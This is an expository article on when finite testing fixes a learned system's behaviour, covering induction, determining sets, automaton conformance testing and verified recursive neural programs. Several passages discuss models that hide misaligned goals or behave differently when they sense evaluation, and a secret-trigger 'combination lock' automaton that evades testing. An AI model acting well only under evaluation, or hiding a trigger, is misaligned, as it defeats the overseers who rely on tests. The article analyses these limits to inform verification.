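# When does a learned system's behaviour on a base set fix its behaviour on new inputs?

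## What it means for a base set to fix behaviour

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. The most prominent today are neural networks, which are long formulas that turn numbers into other numbers through multiplication, addition and a few simple fixed functions. The adjustable numbers in a network's formula are called weights. The architecture is the formula's shape, which includes how many steps it has, what feeds into what, and where each weight sits. Engineers choose the architecture by hand, and a training algorithm then sets the weights. The algorithm compares the network's outputs on example inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the two are close.

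A learned system's base set is the set of inputs on which somebody has observed or checked its behaviour. For a spam filter the base set might be a hundred thousand emails, and for a sorting program it might be every list of up to six small numbers. In both cases, nearly all the inputs the system will receive in use are outside the base set. Most people take good results on the base set as grounds for some confidence about those other inputs. A stricter question is when correct behaviour on the base set, together with whatever else is true of the system, proves correct behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.

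### Why observations alone leave the rule open

Observations alone never amount to such a proof, as a lookup table shows. Suppose a system answers yes or no to strings of twenty binary digits, and a tester tries a million of the 1,048,576 possible strings and finds every answer right. A table that stores those million answers and fills the remaining 48,576 rows at random would pass the same test. There are 2^48,576 ways to fill those rows, and on any particular untested string exactly half of the resulting tables are wrong. So the million correct answers do not narrow down the answer on that string at all. If strings can have any length, infinitely many remain untested however long the tester keeps going.

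The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, however, that if a function has only finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it has no bugs. But then the base set is the whole domain, so there are no new inputs.

Philosophers studied this problem long before machine learning existed. Inductive inference means drawing a general conclusion, or a prediction, from observed instances without a proof that it holds for the rest. *The Problem of Induction*, an encyclopedia entry by Henderson, reconstructs David Hume's classic 1739 argument that such inference has no basis in reason. Inductive inferences seem to rest on a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that pure reasoning cannot establish this principle,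 because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". He argued that experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. He concluded that people make these inferences out of custom.

Nelson Goodman, a twentieth-century American philosopher, added that the past is uniform in too many ways at once. In his example, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, every emerald examined before some time t was green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will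 be blue.

The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this is not a neutral reason to prefer "green", because speakers whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that people project the better entrenched word, the one that has figured in more past predictions. This describes a practice but doesn't prove that the practice will succeed. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, disputes that the riddle adds anything to the old point that a pattern can continue in many ways, since the supposed novelty depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies. The old point is already a problem for learned systems, whether or not the riddle adds to it.

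Saul Kripke's version, from a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about arithmetic and so comes closest to testing a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now computes 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant another function, "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise yields 5. On that reading the right answer is 5, and every earlier sum the person did is consistent with it. Citing what the person is disposed to answer does not refute the sceptic, because dispositions cover only numbers small enough for a human being to handle, and the sceptic can choose a function that differs from addition only for larger numbers.

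Kripke's main concern was whether any fact makes it true that a person means one function and not the other. The problem is milder for a neural network, because its weights and the rules of arithmetic that apply to them are recorded, and these determine the function that the network, as described, computes. But a tester has no way to recover that function from finitely many answers.

### Hypothesis classes and determining sets

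Hume's argument leaves room for a deductive solution. Henderson remarks that a deductive argument could establish that the unobserved resembles the observed, given suitable premises, as long as nobody claims to know those premises independently of experience. For a learned system, the useful premise is usually a restriction on which functions the system could be computing.

Write X for the set of possible inputs and Y for the set of possible outputs. A hypothesis class H is the set of functions from X to Y to which one assumes the system belongs, for example all the functions that networks of one architecture can compute. A set S of inputs is a determining set for H if the following holds for every f and g in H:

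If f(s) = g(s) for all s in S, then f(x) = g(x) for all x in X.

If S is a determining set for H, any two functions in H that agree on S agree everywhere. If H contains every function from X to Y, as it does for a lookup table, and there are at least two possible outputs, then the only determining set is X itself, because for any input left out, H contains two functions that differ only on that input.

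Let H be the polynomials of degree at most d, with real inputs and outputs. Any d + 1 distinct points form a determining set. If two polynomials in H agree at these points, their difference has degree at most d and is zero at all d + 1 of them. A polynomial of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere has at most d zeros, so the difference is zero everywhere and the two polynomials are the same.

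Suppose a system computes a polynomial of degree at most 2 and returns 1, 3 and 7 on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It must be computing x² + x + 1, so its output on 10 must be 111. If the polynomial can have degree 3, these three outputs no longer fix the output on 10, because adding c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c leaves them unchanged but changes the output on 10 by 720c. If the degree has no limit, no finite set of tested inputs is enough, because we can always add a polynomial that is zero at every tested input but not at the new one.

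The target function has to be in the class too. Suppose the system was meant to compute 2^(x+1) − 1, which also takes the values 1, 3 and 7 on 0, 1 and 2. The quadratic system passes all three tests, and the tests identify the function it computes, but that function is not the target. On input 10 the system returns 111, and the right answer is 2,047.

### Induction as a method of proof

Mathematical induction is a form of deduction, despite sharing its name with inductive inference. To prove a statement for every whole number, one proves it for 0, and then proves that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The second part, called the inductive step, is a proved rule that extends correctness from some inputs to further ones. Structural induction does the same for objects built from smaller ones, such as lists, trees or formulas. One proves the statement for the simplest objects, and then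 proves, for each way of building a larger object, that the statement holds for the whole if it holds for the parts.

A program can sum a list by adding the first number to the sum of the rest, and returning 0 for the empty list. This program is correct on the empty list. If it is correct on the rest of a list, it is also correct on the full list, because it only has to add the first number. It is therefore correct on every list. A reader can check both premises in the program's text, but a tester who sees only outputs could not establish the second premise even after seeing the program sum a billion lists correctly.

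The same kind of reasoning can show that a few values fix a function everywhere. Let f assign a number to every string of letters, and suppose it obeys the law

f(uv) = f(u) + f(v),

where uv is the string u followed by the string v. Then the values of f on single letters settle all the others. The value on "abba" has to be f(a) + f(b) + f(b) + f(a). The empty string must have value 0, since joining it to itself changes nothing and so its value equals twice itself. Any longer string is a shorter string plus one letter, which gives the inductive step. For the English alphabet, 26 values are a determining set for the class of functions that obey the law. If every letter has the value 1, f measures length, and if "a" has the value 1 and all other letters 0, f counts the a's.

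This is a case of finite generation. A finite number of generators (here the letters) and a fixed operation (here joining strings) produce every input, so if a function respects the operation, its values on the generators determine its values on all inputs.

The conclusion about longer strings in this example depends almost entirely on the law, which is itself a claim about infinitely many inputs. A function could return the length of any string of up to a thousand letters and 0 for anything longer. It would agree with the length function on all 26 letters and pass every check of the law in which the joined string has at most a thousand letters. Testing the law on many pairs of strings only produces another base set, and the law could still fail on untested pairs. So the law has to be established from something other than the outputs, either the architecture or a proof about the particular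 system. A program that reads one letter at a time and adds a stored number to a running total satisfies the law by construction, provided that the total can grow without limit. If the counter stops at 255, the law fails on long strings, and the 26 single-letter tests would not detect this.

### Every finite class has a determining set

Any hypothesis class of N distinct functions has a determining set of at most N − 1 inputs, even if the class follows no convenient law and there are infinitely many possible inputs.

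We start with no test inputs and all N functions in a single group. Whenever a group contains two different functions, we add an input on which they differ and divide each group according to its functions' outputs on that input. Each addition splits at least one group, so the number of groups grows by at least one. That number starts at 1 and cannot exceed N, so after at most N − 1 additions every function is alone in its group. Any two functions that agree on all the chosen inputs are then the same function.

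For functions with yes-or-no outputs on a finite domain, this is close to a theorem J. A. Bondy published in 1972. As *Another Algebraic Proof of Bondy's Theorem on Induced Subsets* (2000) states it, given n distinct subsets of a set with n elements, it is always possible to delete one element from the set and keep the subsets distinct.

The result applies to every neural network that runs on an actual computer. If a network has W weights, each stored in b bits, then there are at most 2^(bW) settings of the weights. With the architecture and arithmetic fixed, these settings give at most 2^(bW) functions, so a finite determining set exists.

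This limits what the philosophical arguments can show about AI. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan claims to have proved that no one can know whether a large language model (a network trained to produce text) has learned a "misaligned" version of its goals until after it misbehaves. His argument in Live Science's *If any AI became 'misaligned' then the system would hide it* has the same form as Goodman's. He compares "tell humans the truth" with a variant that matches it in every situation anyone has tested. He is right about the class of all functions, but a given model comes from a finite class, and some finite set of tests would settle which function in that class it computes, so underdetermination alone does not show that testing can never settle the question.

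In practice, though, much of his conclusion still holds because that set is so large. Arvan's figure for a language model is 1.75 trillion parameters, or weights. At sixteen bits each, they take up 28 trillion bits, and the bound N − 1 has over eight trillion digits. A cleverly chosen set could be far smaller, but k yes-or-no tests have only 2^k possible patterns of results, so telling N functions apart takes at least log₂ N tests. If every setting of the weights computed a different function, that would be at least 28 trillion tests.

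Where the true figure falls in this range depends on the class, and one simple class is at the top. It consists of N + 1 functions on N inputs: one that never misbehaves and, for each input, one that misbehaves on that input only. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples needed, in the worst case, to single out one function from the rest. *On teaching sets of k-threshold functions* (2015) cites the result that this class has a teaching dimension of at least N. The worst case is the function that never misbehaves, because a tester has to try every input to certify it, while a single test at the right input identifies any of the faulty ones.

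*Witness sets for families of binary vectors*, by Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues, bounds the average number of tests instead. It proves that in a family of N yes-or-no functions, the numbers of tests needed to single out each function add up to at most a constant times N^(3/2), so the average is at most on the order of √N. This is far fewer than N − 1, but it doesn't help with a particular function that needs many more tests than average, and a function with no hidden exceptions can easily be one of these.

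The proof also gives no method for finding the test inputs, though each stage requires an input on which two functions differ. For functions on strings, the length complexity of a class is the input length within which any two different functions of bounded description size must differ. Only finitely many functions have descriptions below a given size, so this length is always finite, and all the strings up to it form a determining set. But for some classes of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, no algorithm can compute this length.

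Not everyone who evaluates a system can confirm that it belongs to the class. A developer with the code and weights can check the architecture directly, but a customer who can only query the system has to take someone's word for it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a hard form of this problem, in which the system's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being evaluated. It proves that finite behavioural tests then cannot in general identify what the system has learned to aim at. The tests only narrow the candidates to a group that the evaluator cannot tell apart, like one of the unsplit groups in the proof above, and that group may include systems that behave badly once the evaluation is over.

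### Equality with a target, and meeting a specification

So far we have asked which function a system computes, but people who deploy a system often want to know whether it meets a specification, a precise statement of which outputs count as correct or safe. Many different functions may satisfy the same specification. For example, if a controller's output must never exceed some limit, any function whose outputs stay within that limit is acceptable. Equality with a known target function is a much stronger guarantee, but it requires a target. Sorting has one, but nobody has a reference function for "answer this medical question well".

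Tests support the two guarantees in different ways. Suppose the specification is that the output must not be negative for any input between 0 and 1. If the system computes a straight line, checking the outputs at 0 and 1 is enough, because a line that is not negative at either end is not negative in between. If it computes a quadratic, no finite number of pass-or-fail checks inside the interval is enough, because a quadratic can dip just below zero between two neighbouring test points. But three exact output values determine the quadratic, and its lowest point on the interval can then be calculated. In that case the tests establish which function the system computes, and the guarantee comes from reasoning about that function.

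Verification means proving, from a system's description, that it meets a specification on every input in a stated domain. The guarantee does not depend on testing the system on a base set. The difficulty lies instead in writing the specification and proving that the system meets it.

Most machine learning aims for less than either guarantee. Exact learning means learning a function so that it is right on every input. The usual standard is statistical generalisation, which means a low average error on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. A random sample of test inputs can support that with a stated probability, without any determining set, but a low average leaves room for errors on rare inputs. This standard also assumes that the distribution stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training or testing and the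 distribution in use, and it can arise from ordinary use. For example, a network trained and tested on sums of up to ten digits might have an error rate close to zero on such sums. If a user then enters two thirty-digit numbers, a correct answer requires length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. The error rate on ten-digit sums does not bound the error rate on these longer sums.

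## Finite automata and complete test suites

A finite automaton is a program whose entire memory is one state out of a fixed, finite list. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, theorists worked out which finite sets of tests determine an automaton's behaviour on every string, however long.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of an input alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of a state and a symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if reading the string from the start state ends in an accepting state, and rejects it otherwise. A Mealy machine emits an output symbol at every transition instead of having accepting states, so it turns a string of inputs into an equally long string of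 outputs. Mealy machines are a common model for vending machines, network protocols and control software.

The parity machine will serve as an example. It is a DFA with two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The machine starts in "even", which is also its only accepting state, so it accepts exactly the strings with an even number of ones.

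### How long two automata can agree before they differ

If a DFA with m states and a DFA with n states agree on every string of length up to m + n − 2, they agree on every string. This theorem goes back to Edward Moore's work of 1956. In the previous section's terms, the strings of length up to 2n − 2 are therefore a determining set for the class of DFAs with at most n states.

To prove this, we pool the states of both automata and divide them into two groups, accepting and rejecting. (If all m + n states are of one kind, the automata trivially agree.) In each round, we split any group in which some symbol sends two members to different groups. After k rounds, two states share a group exactly when every string of length up to k gives the same answer from both.

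If a round splits no group, the next round starts from the same groups, so no later round splits any either. Every earlier round adds at least one group. Since we begin with two groups and m + n states can form at most m + n groups, at most m + n − 2 rounds can split anything. Two start states that are still in the same group after those rounds give the same answers on every input.

The same argument gives m + n − 1 for Mealy machines, because the empty string produces no output and so the first split takes one symbol.

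### What a hidden deviation costs

Suppose an impostor agrees with the parity machine on every string shorter than 100 symbols but gets some string of length 100 wrong. Then it has at least 100 states. With n = 2, the theorem implies that an impostor with m states that agrees with parity on every string up to length m agrees with it on all strings, so an impostor with 99 states or fewer would make no errors.

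One hundred states are also enough. We number them 0 to 99, use them to count the ones read so far, and make the even-numbered states accepting. State 99 is the last, so reading another 1 leaves the machine there. It therefore classifies a string of 100 ones as odd, and this is the shortest string it gets wrong.

So an automaton whose first deviation comes on a longer string needs more states. A tester who can bound the number of states can therefore rule out any deviation by checking every string up to a certain length. For example, if an automaton has at most 50 states and matches parity on every string of up to 50 symbols, it computes parity on strings of any length.

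Unfortunately, an automaton needs little memory to have many states. Seven bits are enough for a hundred states, and every further bit doubles the number. Testing every binary string of length up to 100, however, would take about 2.5 × 10^30 tests. The counting impostor is easy to catch without trying them all, because a long random string will usually contain more than 99 ones and then has about an even chance of exposing it. A combination lock is much harder to catch. This is an automaton that computes parity correctly unless its input begins with a secret string of 100 binary digits, after which it always gives the wrong answer. It needs 102 states, one for each of the 100 stages of a partly entered secret and the two ordinary parity states for everything else. A random string of 100 digits exposes it with probability 2^−100.

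### The W-method

If a tester already has a specification, an automaton that defines the correct behaviour, and only wants to check whether an implementation matches it, testing all strings up to Moore's bound is unnecessary. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found a smaller suite, which testers call the W-method.

Suppose the specification has n states, no two of which accept the same strings, and the implementation has at most n + k states. The tester builds the test suite from three sets of strings. The state cover contains, for each state of the specification, a string that leads there (for the start state, the empty string). The middle strings are all strings of length up to k + 1. The set W of distinguishing suffixes contains, for every two states of the specification, a string that one accepts and the other rejects. The test suite consists of every string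 made by joining a string from the state cover, a middle string and a suffix from W, in that order. The tester resets the implementation before each test.

In *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) split the proof that this suffices into two steps. Suppose the implementation passes.

- The strings in the state cover lead to n different states of the implementation, because the suffixes get different answers there. That leaves at most k other states. As long as some reachable state is still missing, one more symbol reaches at least one new state, so k further symbols are enough to reach them all. The state cover followed by up to k symbols therefore visits every reachable state of the implementation.
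- Take any string u from this enlarged cover and any symbol a. After ua, the implementation is in some state q, and some string v in the enlarged cover also leads to q. The suite includes both ua and v followed by every suffix in W. As the implementation passed, the specification's states after ua and after v give the same answers on all of W, which means that they are the same state.

The second step is an inductive step in the sense of the previous section. If the two machines are in matching states, they are still in matching states one symbol later, so they match after any number of symbols. The finite suite has checked that matching survives one more symbol at every state the implementation can reach.

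For the parity machine, the state cover is the empty string and 1, and the only suffix needed is the empty string. With k = 0, the suite consists of the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. If an automaton with at most two states answers all five correctly, it computes parity on all strings.

For k extra states, the suite has 3·2^(k+1) − 1 strings, which is 6,143 for ten extra states and about 6.3 million for twenty. The impostor with 100 states has 98 extra states. A suite guaranteed to catch every impostor of that size has about 1.9 × 10^30 strings and would take about 60 trillion years to run at a billion tests per second.

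Larrauri and Bloem (2022) report in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* that, for a specification with n states and i inputs, the number of tests grows in proportion to n²·i^(k+1), where k is the number of extra states the implementation may have. They add that the middle strings, which cause the exponential growth, are unavoidable, and that later methods improve on the W-method in practice but not in the worst case. One published model of a TCP server has 55 states and 13 inputs. For a specification of that size, the formula gives about 39,000 tests with no extra states, 6.6 million with two and 14.6 billion with five.

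### Why some bound is needed

No finite test suite is complete without a bound on the implementation's number of states, since an implementation can behave correctly for as long as the longest test and differently afterwards. Bonifacio and Moura (2015), in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, build such an implementation. They pick a test σ that is not a subsequence of any longer test in the suite, and make |σ| + 1 copies of the specification, where |σ| is the length of σ. The machine moves from one copy to the next as the symbols of σ appear in order, and only the last copy contains a wrong output. The error can appear only on an input that contains σ as a subsequence and continues after it, and no test in the suite does that.

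In the example, the specification has two states, and the tests 0000 and 100 are a complete suite for implementations with at most two states. The construction gives a machine with four reachable states that passes both tests, but on the input 1000 it outputs 1001 where the specification outputs 1000. In general, the construction needs at most (|σ| + 1)·n states, so for any given suite we can calculate a size at which the guarantee certainly no longer holds.

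A tester who has the code or the circuit diagram can bound the number of states by counting the bits of memory, though the resulting bound is usually enormous. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, say that there is typically no sensible way to put a small bound on the number of states of a black box, because one extra yes-or-no variable in the program can double that number.

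### Changing the assumed class

Much recent work therefore replaces the bound on the number of states with a different assumption. The assumed class of implementations, which testers call a fault domain, is what learning theory calls a hypothesis class.

Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the implementation lies within k symbols of a state that the state cover reaches. For the TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, with k = 2, this allows implementations with up to 9,309 states, while the older assumption of at most k extra states allows up to 57. They prove that the W-method and several of its relatives are complete for the larger class, so the same tests support a much stronger conclusion than their inventors claimed. Three other well-known methods, which produce smaller suites, are not complete for this class.

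The gain depends on the extra states being close to the familiar ones. The parity impostor's states form a long chain, and reaching its end from the state cover still takes 98 symbols, so the new assumption does not help there. A combination lock with a long secret also has a long chain of states. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often the faults of real systems fall within their class for small k.

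Kruger and colleagues restrict the middle strings instead. In their toy example, a coffee machine has four inputs: a coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. The tea button never does anything, and in the tester's current model of the machine, neither does the espresso button. A suite that allows for two extra states has 112 tests. If the tester assumes that those two buttons are not needed to reach new states and drops them from the middle strings, 12 tests remain. Nobody can confirm this assumption from the machine's inputs and outputs alone. Kruger and colleagues therefore combine several restricted suites and favour those that have found errors before. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, but it no longer provides a proof.

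Inputs can also be numbers from an infinite range. Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, study machines whose transitions have input conditions such as "x is even" and output formulas such as y = x + 1. Their example has six conditions and five formulas over the integers. If two machines built from these agree on all sequences of the four inputs −11, −2, 7 and 14, they agree on all sequences of integers.

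The proof replaces each number in an arbitrary sequence with one of the four. The replacement meets the same conditions as the original number in both machines, so both follow the same path as before. If the two output formulas differ anywhere under those conditions, they also differ on the replacement. For instance, a faulty version of the example checks whether numbers are positive instead of odd. The inputs 7 and 14 reveal the fault because the last output is 15 instead of 14. A finite suite still requires a bound on the number of states, a reliable reset and a complete list of the possible conditions and formulas. For learning an unknown machine, Huang and Peleska expect static analysis of the source code to supply that list, so the method requires access to the code.

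A non-deterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one path ends in acceptance. It can be much smaller than any equivalent DFA. For example, recognising strings of a's and b's whose third letter from the end is "a" takes four states instead of eight, and the gap grows exponentially as the position moves further from the end. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to such machines and gives a suite of 24 strings for this example. Across this family of examples, the suites grow quadratically, while those for the equivalent DFAs grow exponentially. But the smaller suite covers a different class of implementations, whose deterministic members have at most four states.

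### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, learns an unknown automaton without a specification, using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a given string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a string on which the two automata disagree.

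L* keeps a table whose rows are strings that lead to states and whose columns are suffixes. It fills each cell with a membership query, which checks whether the machine accepts the row's string followed by the column's suffix. Rows with different entries must belong to different states. If adding one symbol to a row's string gives a pattern of entries that no existing row has, L* adds the longer string as a new row. If two rows have the same entries but differ once the same symbol is added to both, L* adds a column that separates them. Once neither happens, each distinct pattern becomes a state of a hypothesis automaton. A counterexample to the hypothesis adds rows and leads to at least one more state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries to learn an automaton with n states.

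On the parity machine, L* begins with the empty string as its only row and only column. The string 1 gives a new pattern, so it becomes a row, while 0, 10 and 11 give nothing new. After five membership queries, L* has a correct two-state hypothesis. The same five queries give the same hypothesis on the impostor with 100 states, where it is wrong, so L* depends on the equivalence query to distinguish the two machines.

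A black box cannot answer an equivalence query, so in practice testing replaces it. Testing on random strings gives a statistical guarantee. Passing a W-method suite, with the hypothesis as the specification, proves that the machine is equivalent to the hypothesis if it has at most k more states. If k is below 98, the impostor passes the suite for a parity machine.

Researchers have used L* to extract automata from recurrent neural networks. Like an automaton, a recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state after each symbol. This hidden state is a list of numbers, which the network updates by a fixed formula with learned weights. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a method in 2018 that answers membership queries by running the trained network. For equivalence queries, the method compares the hypothesis with a coarse partition of the network's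 hidden states and refines the partition when the two conflict.

A disagreement found this way is conclusive, because one can confirm it by running the network on the string. If the intended rule is known, the disagreement may also reveal an error by the network that ordinary testing missed. Agreement shows only that the extracted automaton matches the network on the strings tested. A proof that the automaton never accepts some bad string does not carry over to the network unless the two are equivalent, and establishing equivalence again requires a bound on the number of states. A network whose hidden state consists of 100 numbers of 16 bits each is strictly a finite automaton, but its hidden state has 2^1,600 possible values, and a W-method suite for that many states would be too large to run. If we idealise the hidden state as exact real numbers, there may be no equivalent finite automaton.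 Proofs about recurrent networks therefore tend to use a verification technique based on inductive invariants, which are properties of the hidden state that every update preserves.

### Weighted automata and Hankel matrices

There is one kind of recurrent model for which the bound can be on something other than a count of states. A weighted automaton of dimension n keeps a row of n numbers. It starts from a fixed row α, multiplies it by an n × n matrix A_a whenever it reads the symbol a, and finally multiplies by a fixed column β to get a single number. For a string w = abc the output is

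f(w) = α A_a A_b A_c β.

A recurrent network whose update is linear for each symbol, with no other functions applied between updates, is a weighted automaton. Its row can take infinitely many values, so the partition argument no longer applies, but a similar argument works using dimension. The rows produced by strings of length up to k span a space. Each time k grows by one, that space either gains at least one dimension or never grows again. Applying this to two weighted automata side by side shows that if they have dimensions m and n and agree on all strings of length up to m + n − 1, they agree on all strings.

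The Hankel matrix of f is an infinite table of f's outputs, with a row for every string u, a column for every string v, and the entry f(uv) where they meet. If f comes from a weighted automaton of dimension n, each entry is the automaton's row vector after reading u multiplied by a column vector that depends only on v. The matrix therefore has rank at most n, so at most n of its rows are linearly independent.

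We can therefore rebuild the whole function from a finite block of the Hankel matrix. We choose n strings as rows and n as columns, including the empty string in both, so that the n × n block B is invertible. For each symbol a, we also record the block B_a, whose entry for row u and column v is f(uav). Then B⁻¹B_a equals the matrix A_a up to a change of coordinates that cancels when we compute f. The row and column of B for the empty string determine α and β in the same coordinates. For an alphabet of i symbols, at most (1 + i)n² outputs fix the value of f on every string.

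If the alphabet has only one symbol, a string is determined by its length, so f is a sequence of numbers. Suppose its first four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2 and the dimension is at most 2. The block with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1) is invertible, and the shifted block has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Together they force each later value to be the sum of the two before it, so f(10) = 55. If the dimension can be 3, the rule may instead be to add the last three values. That sequence also begins 0, 1, 1, 2, but its next value is 4 and f(10) = 149.

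Kocsis and colleagues use the same algebra to build a complete test suite for weighted automata with integer weights. In their four-state example, the empty string, a, aa and aaa lead to four configurations whose linear combinations produce every other reachable configuration, so these strings serve as both the state cover and the suffixes. The suite again has 24 strings, but it requires exact outputs. Kocsis and colleagues say the method needs further analysis for probabilistic systems, where a tester can only estimate an output distribution by sampling.

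## Recursive neural programs checked on finitely many cases

A recurrent network carries its hidden state from one step to the next, so an early part of a long input can affect its behaviour much later, and testing a manageable number of inputs can't rule this out. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, avoided this problem by resetting the hidden state to zero at regular points. The network's decisions then depend only on short sequences of observations, and some tasks have few enough of these sequences to check them all. They describe the result as the first proof that a trained neural program is correct on inputs of every size.

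### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

Their starting point was the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, or NPI, a design by Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas. It is a recurrent network that runs a set of named programs. The data sit outside the network on a scratch pad. Pointers mark a few cells, and the network receives only what those cells contain. At step t it updates its hidden state by

h_t = f(s_t, p_t, h_{t−1}),

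where s_t encodes the observed cells and the current program's arguments, and p_t stands for the current program. From h_t the network computes which program to call next, with what arguments, and whether the current program should end.

Ordinary code carries out the primitive programs, which write a digit, swap two numbers or move a pointer. A call to any other program works like an ordinary function call. The interpreter saves the caller's hidden state on a stack, starts the called program with a hidden state of zero, and restores the saved state when the called program returns. The network's decision at the k-th step of a call therefore depends only on the k observations since that call began. If there are finitely many possible observations and no call exceeds a fixed number of steps, only finitely many sequences of observations can arise within a call.

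In the original NPI, some calls lasted longer on longer inputs. Cai and colleagues left the architecture almost unchanged and altered the training data. NPI learns from execution traces, which record the correct next step at each point in a program's run. In the new traces, programs call themselves instead of looping.

### Addition, one column at a time

For addition, the scratch pad has four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer that starts at the rightmost column. The program ADD1 writes the answer digit for the current column and, if necessary, a carry in the next one. LSHIFT moves all four pointers one column to the left. In the recursive version, ADD calls ADD1, then LSHIFT, then itself, and stops when the current column has no numbers.

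For example, to compute 109 + 101, the first call to ADD reads 9 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The second reads 0, 0 and the carry, and writes 1. The third reads 1 and 1 and writes 2. The fourth finds an empty column and stops, leaving 210.

The proof is by induction on the number of columns left to add. The claim is that if a call to ADD starts with the right carry, the network writes the right digits in the current column and every column to its left. If no columns remain, the network only has to stop. Now suppose the claim holds for n columns and a call starts with n + 1. If the network handles the current column correctly, the next call starts with n columns, the right carry and a hidden state of zero. That state doesn't depend on how many columns came before, so the call runs just as it would on a new problem with n columns, for which the claim holds by assumption.

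The remaining step is to check that the network handles the current column correctly whatever digits and carry it contains. The tests have to cover every possible pair of neighbouring columns, rather than single columns, because LSHIFT moves one pointer at a time. Partway through, the network receives some digits from the new column and some from the old one. The right column has two digits and a carry, which give 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. The left column adds 100 pairs of digits, since its carry follows from the right column, so there are 20,000 cases in total.

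The current column can also be the last. Cai and colleagues assume that the two numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. A last column therefore either has two nonzero digits, with or without an incoming carry (162 cases), or is the only column in the problem and contains at least one zero (19 cases). These 181 cases bring the total to 20,181, the number of test problems they report.

In the non-recursive version, a single call to ADD alternates between ADD1 and LSHIFT until the columns run out. Its hidden state persists throughout the call, so the decision at column 1,000 can depend on all 999 columns before it. The state might even count columns, as the parity impostor in the previous section does, and cause an error at column 6,000. Both versions passed every test up to 5,000 digits, and the non-recursive network may well be correct, but only the recursive one has been proved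 correct.

### Building the verification set

For the general argument, let P be the reference program that produced the traces and M the trained network. V is the set of all sequences of step inputs that can occur within one call when P runs on a valid problem. Cai and colleagues have to show that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V,

where P(i) is the step P takes after the sequence i. If this holds, a run of M can never leave V. On any valid problem the first step input is in V, so M takes the same step as P. The scratch pad then changes exactly as it would under P, so the next step input again gives a sequence in V, and the same reasoning applies until the run ends. M therefore reproduces P's entire run, and its answer is right if P's is.

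To build V, they start from every observation that can occur when the main program starts, and follow P's next step from each. If that step is a primitive operation, they work out which observations can come after it. For instance, after a pointer moves left, the cell under it might contain any digit or an end marker. If the step calls another program, they use a record of which observations each program can finish with, given the ones it started with, and refine this record as they go.

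The verification set consists of problems whose runs under P contain exactly the sequences in V. The final check is to run the network on all of these problems and compare its traces with P's step by step.

If V is too small, some valid problem leads to an unchecked sequence, and the network may do anything from there on. This could easily happen if a tester collected V only by running P on many random problems, because a rare combination might never come up. If V is too large, it contains sequences that no valid problem produces, and P may not define a correct next step for them.

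A verification set distinguishes P from everything else the network might compute. It is not a determining set in the full sense, though, because two faulty networks could agree on the whole set and differ on other inputs.

### Training and test results

| Task | Training traces | Largest training input | Verification set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 3 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort, network receives the numbers | 100 | 2 numbers | none |
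| Bubble sort, network receives only comparisons | 3 | 7 numbers | 1 array of 10 numbers |
| Topological sort | 6 | 7 vertices | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 | 5 numbers | 1 array of 10 numbers |

A topological sort orders the vertices of a directed graph so that every edge points forwards. The verified networks all matched the reference program on their verification sets.

Networks trained on the same problems without recursion did much worse on every task except addition and topological sort. Cai and colleagues tested each sorting network on 30 random arrays per length. Non-recursive quicksort was perfect up to length 7, but its accuracy fell to 73.3% at length 11, 20% at length 22 and 0% at length 70. The recursive version scored 100% at every length tested, including 70. For bubble sort with visible numbers, the non-recursive network sorted 6.7% of three-number arrays correctly, and making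 one of the three loops recursive raised this to 23%. Both of these networks scored 0% at length 8, while the fully recursive version still scored 100% at length 90. Recursion also helped with addition and topological sort when training data were very scarce. After training on one graph with five vertices, the recursive topological sort solved every test graph up to 70 vertices, while the non-recursive one solved none with eight or more.

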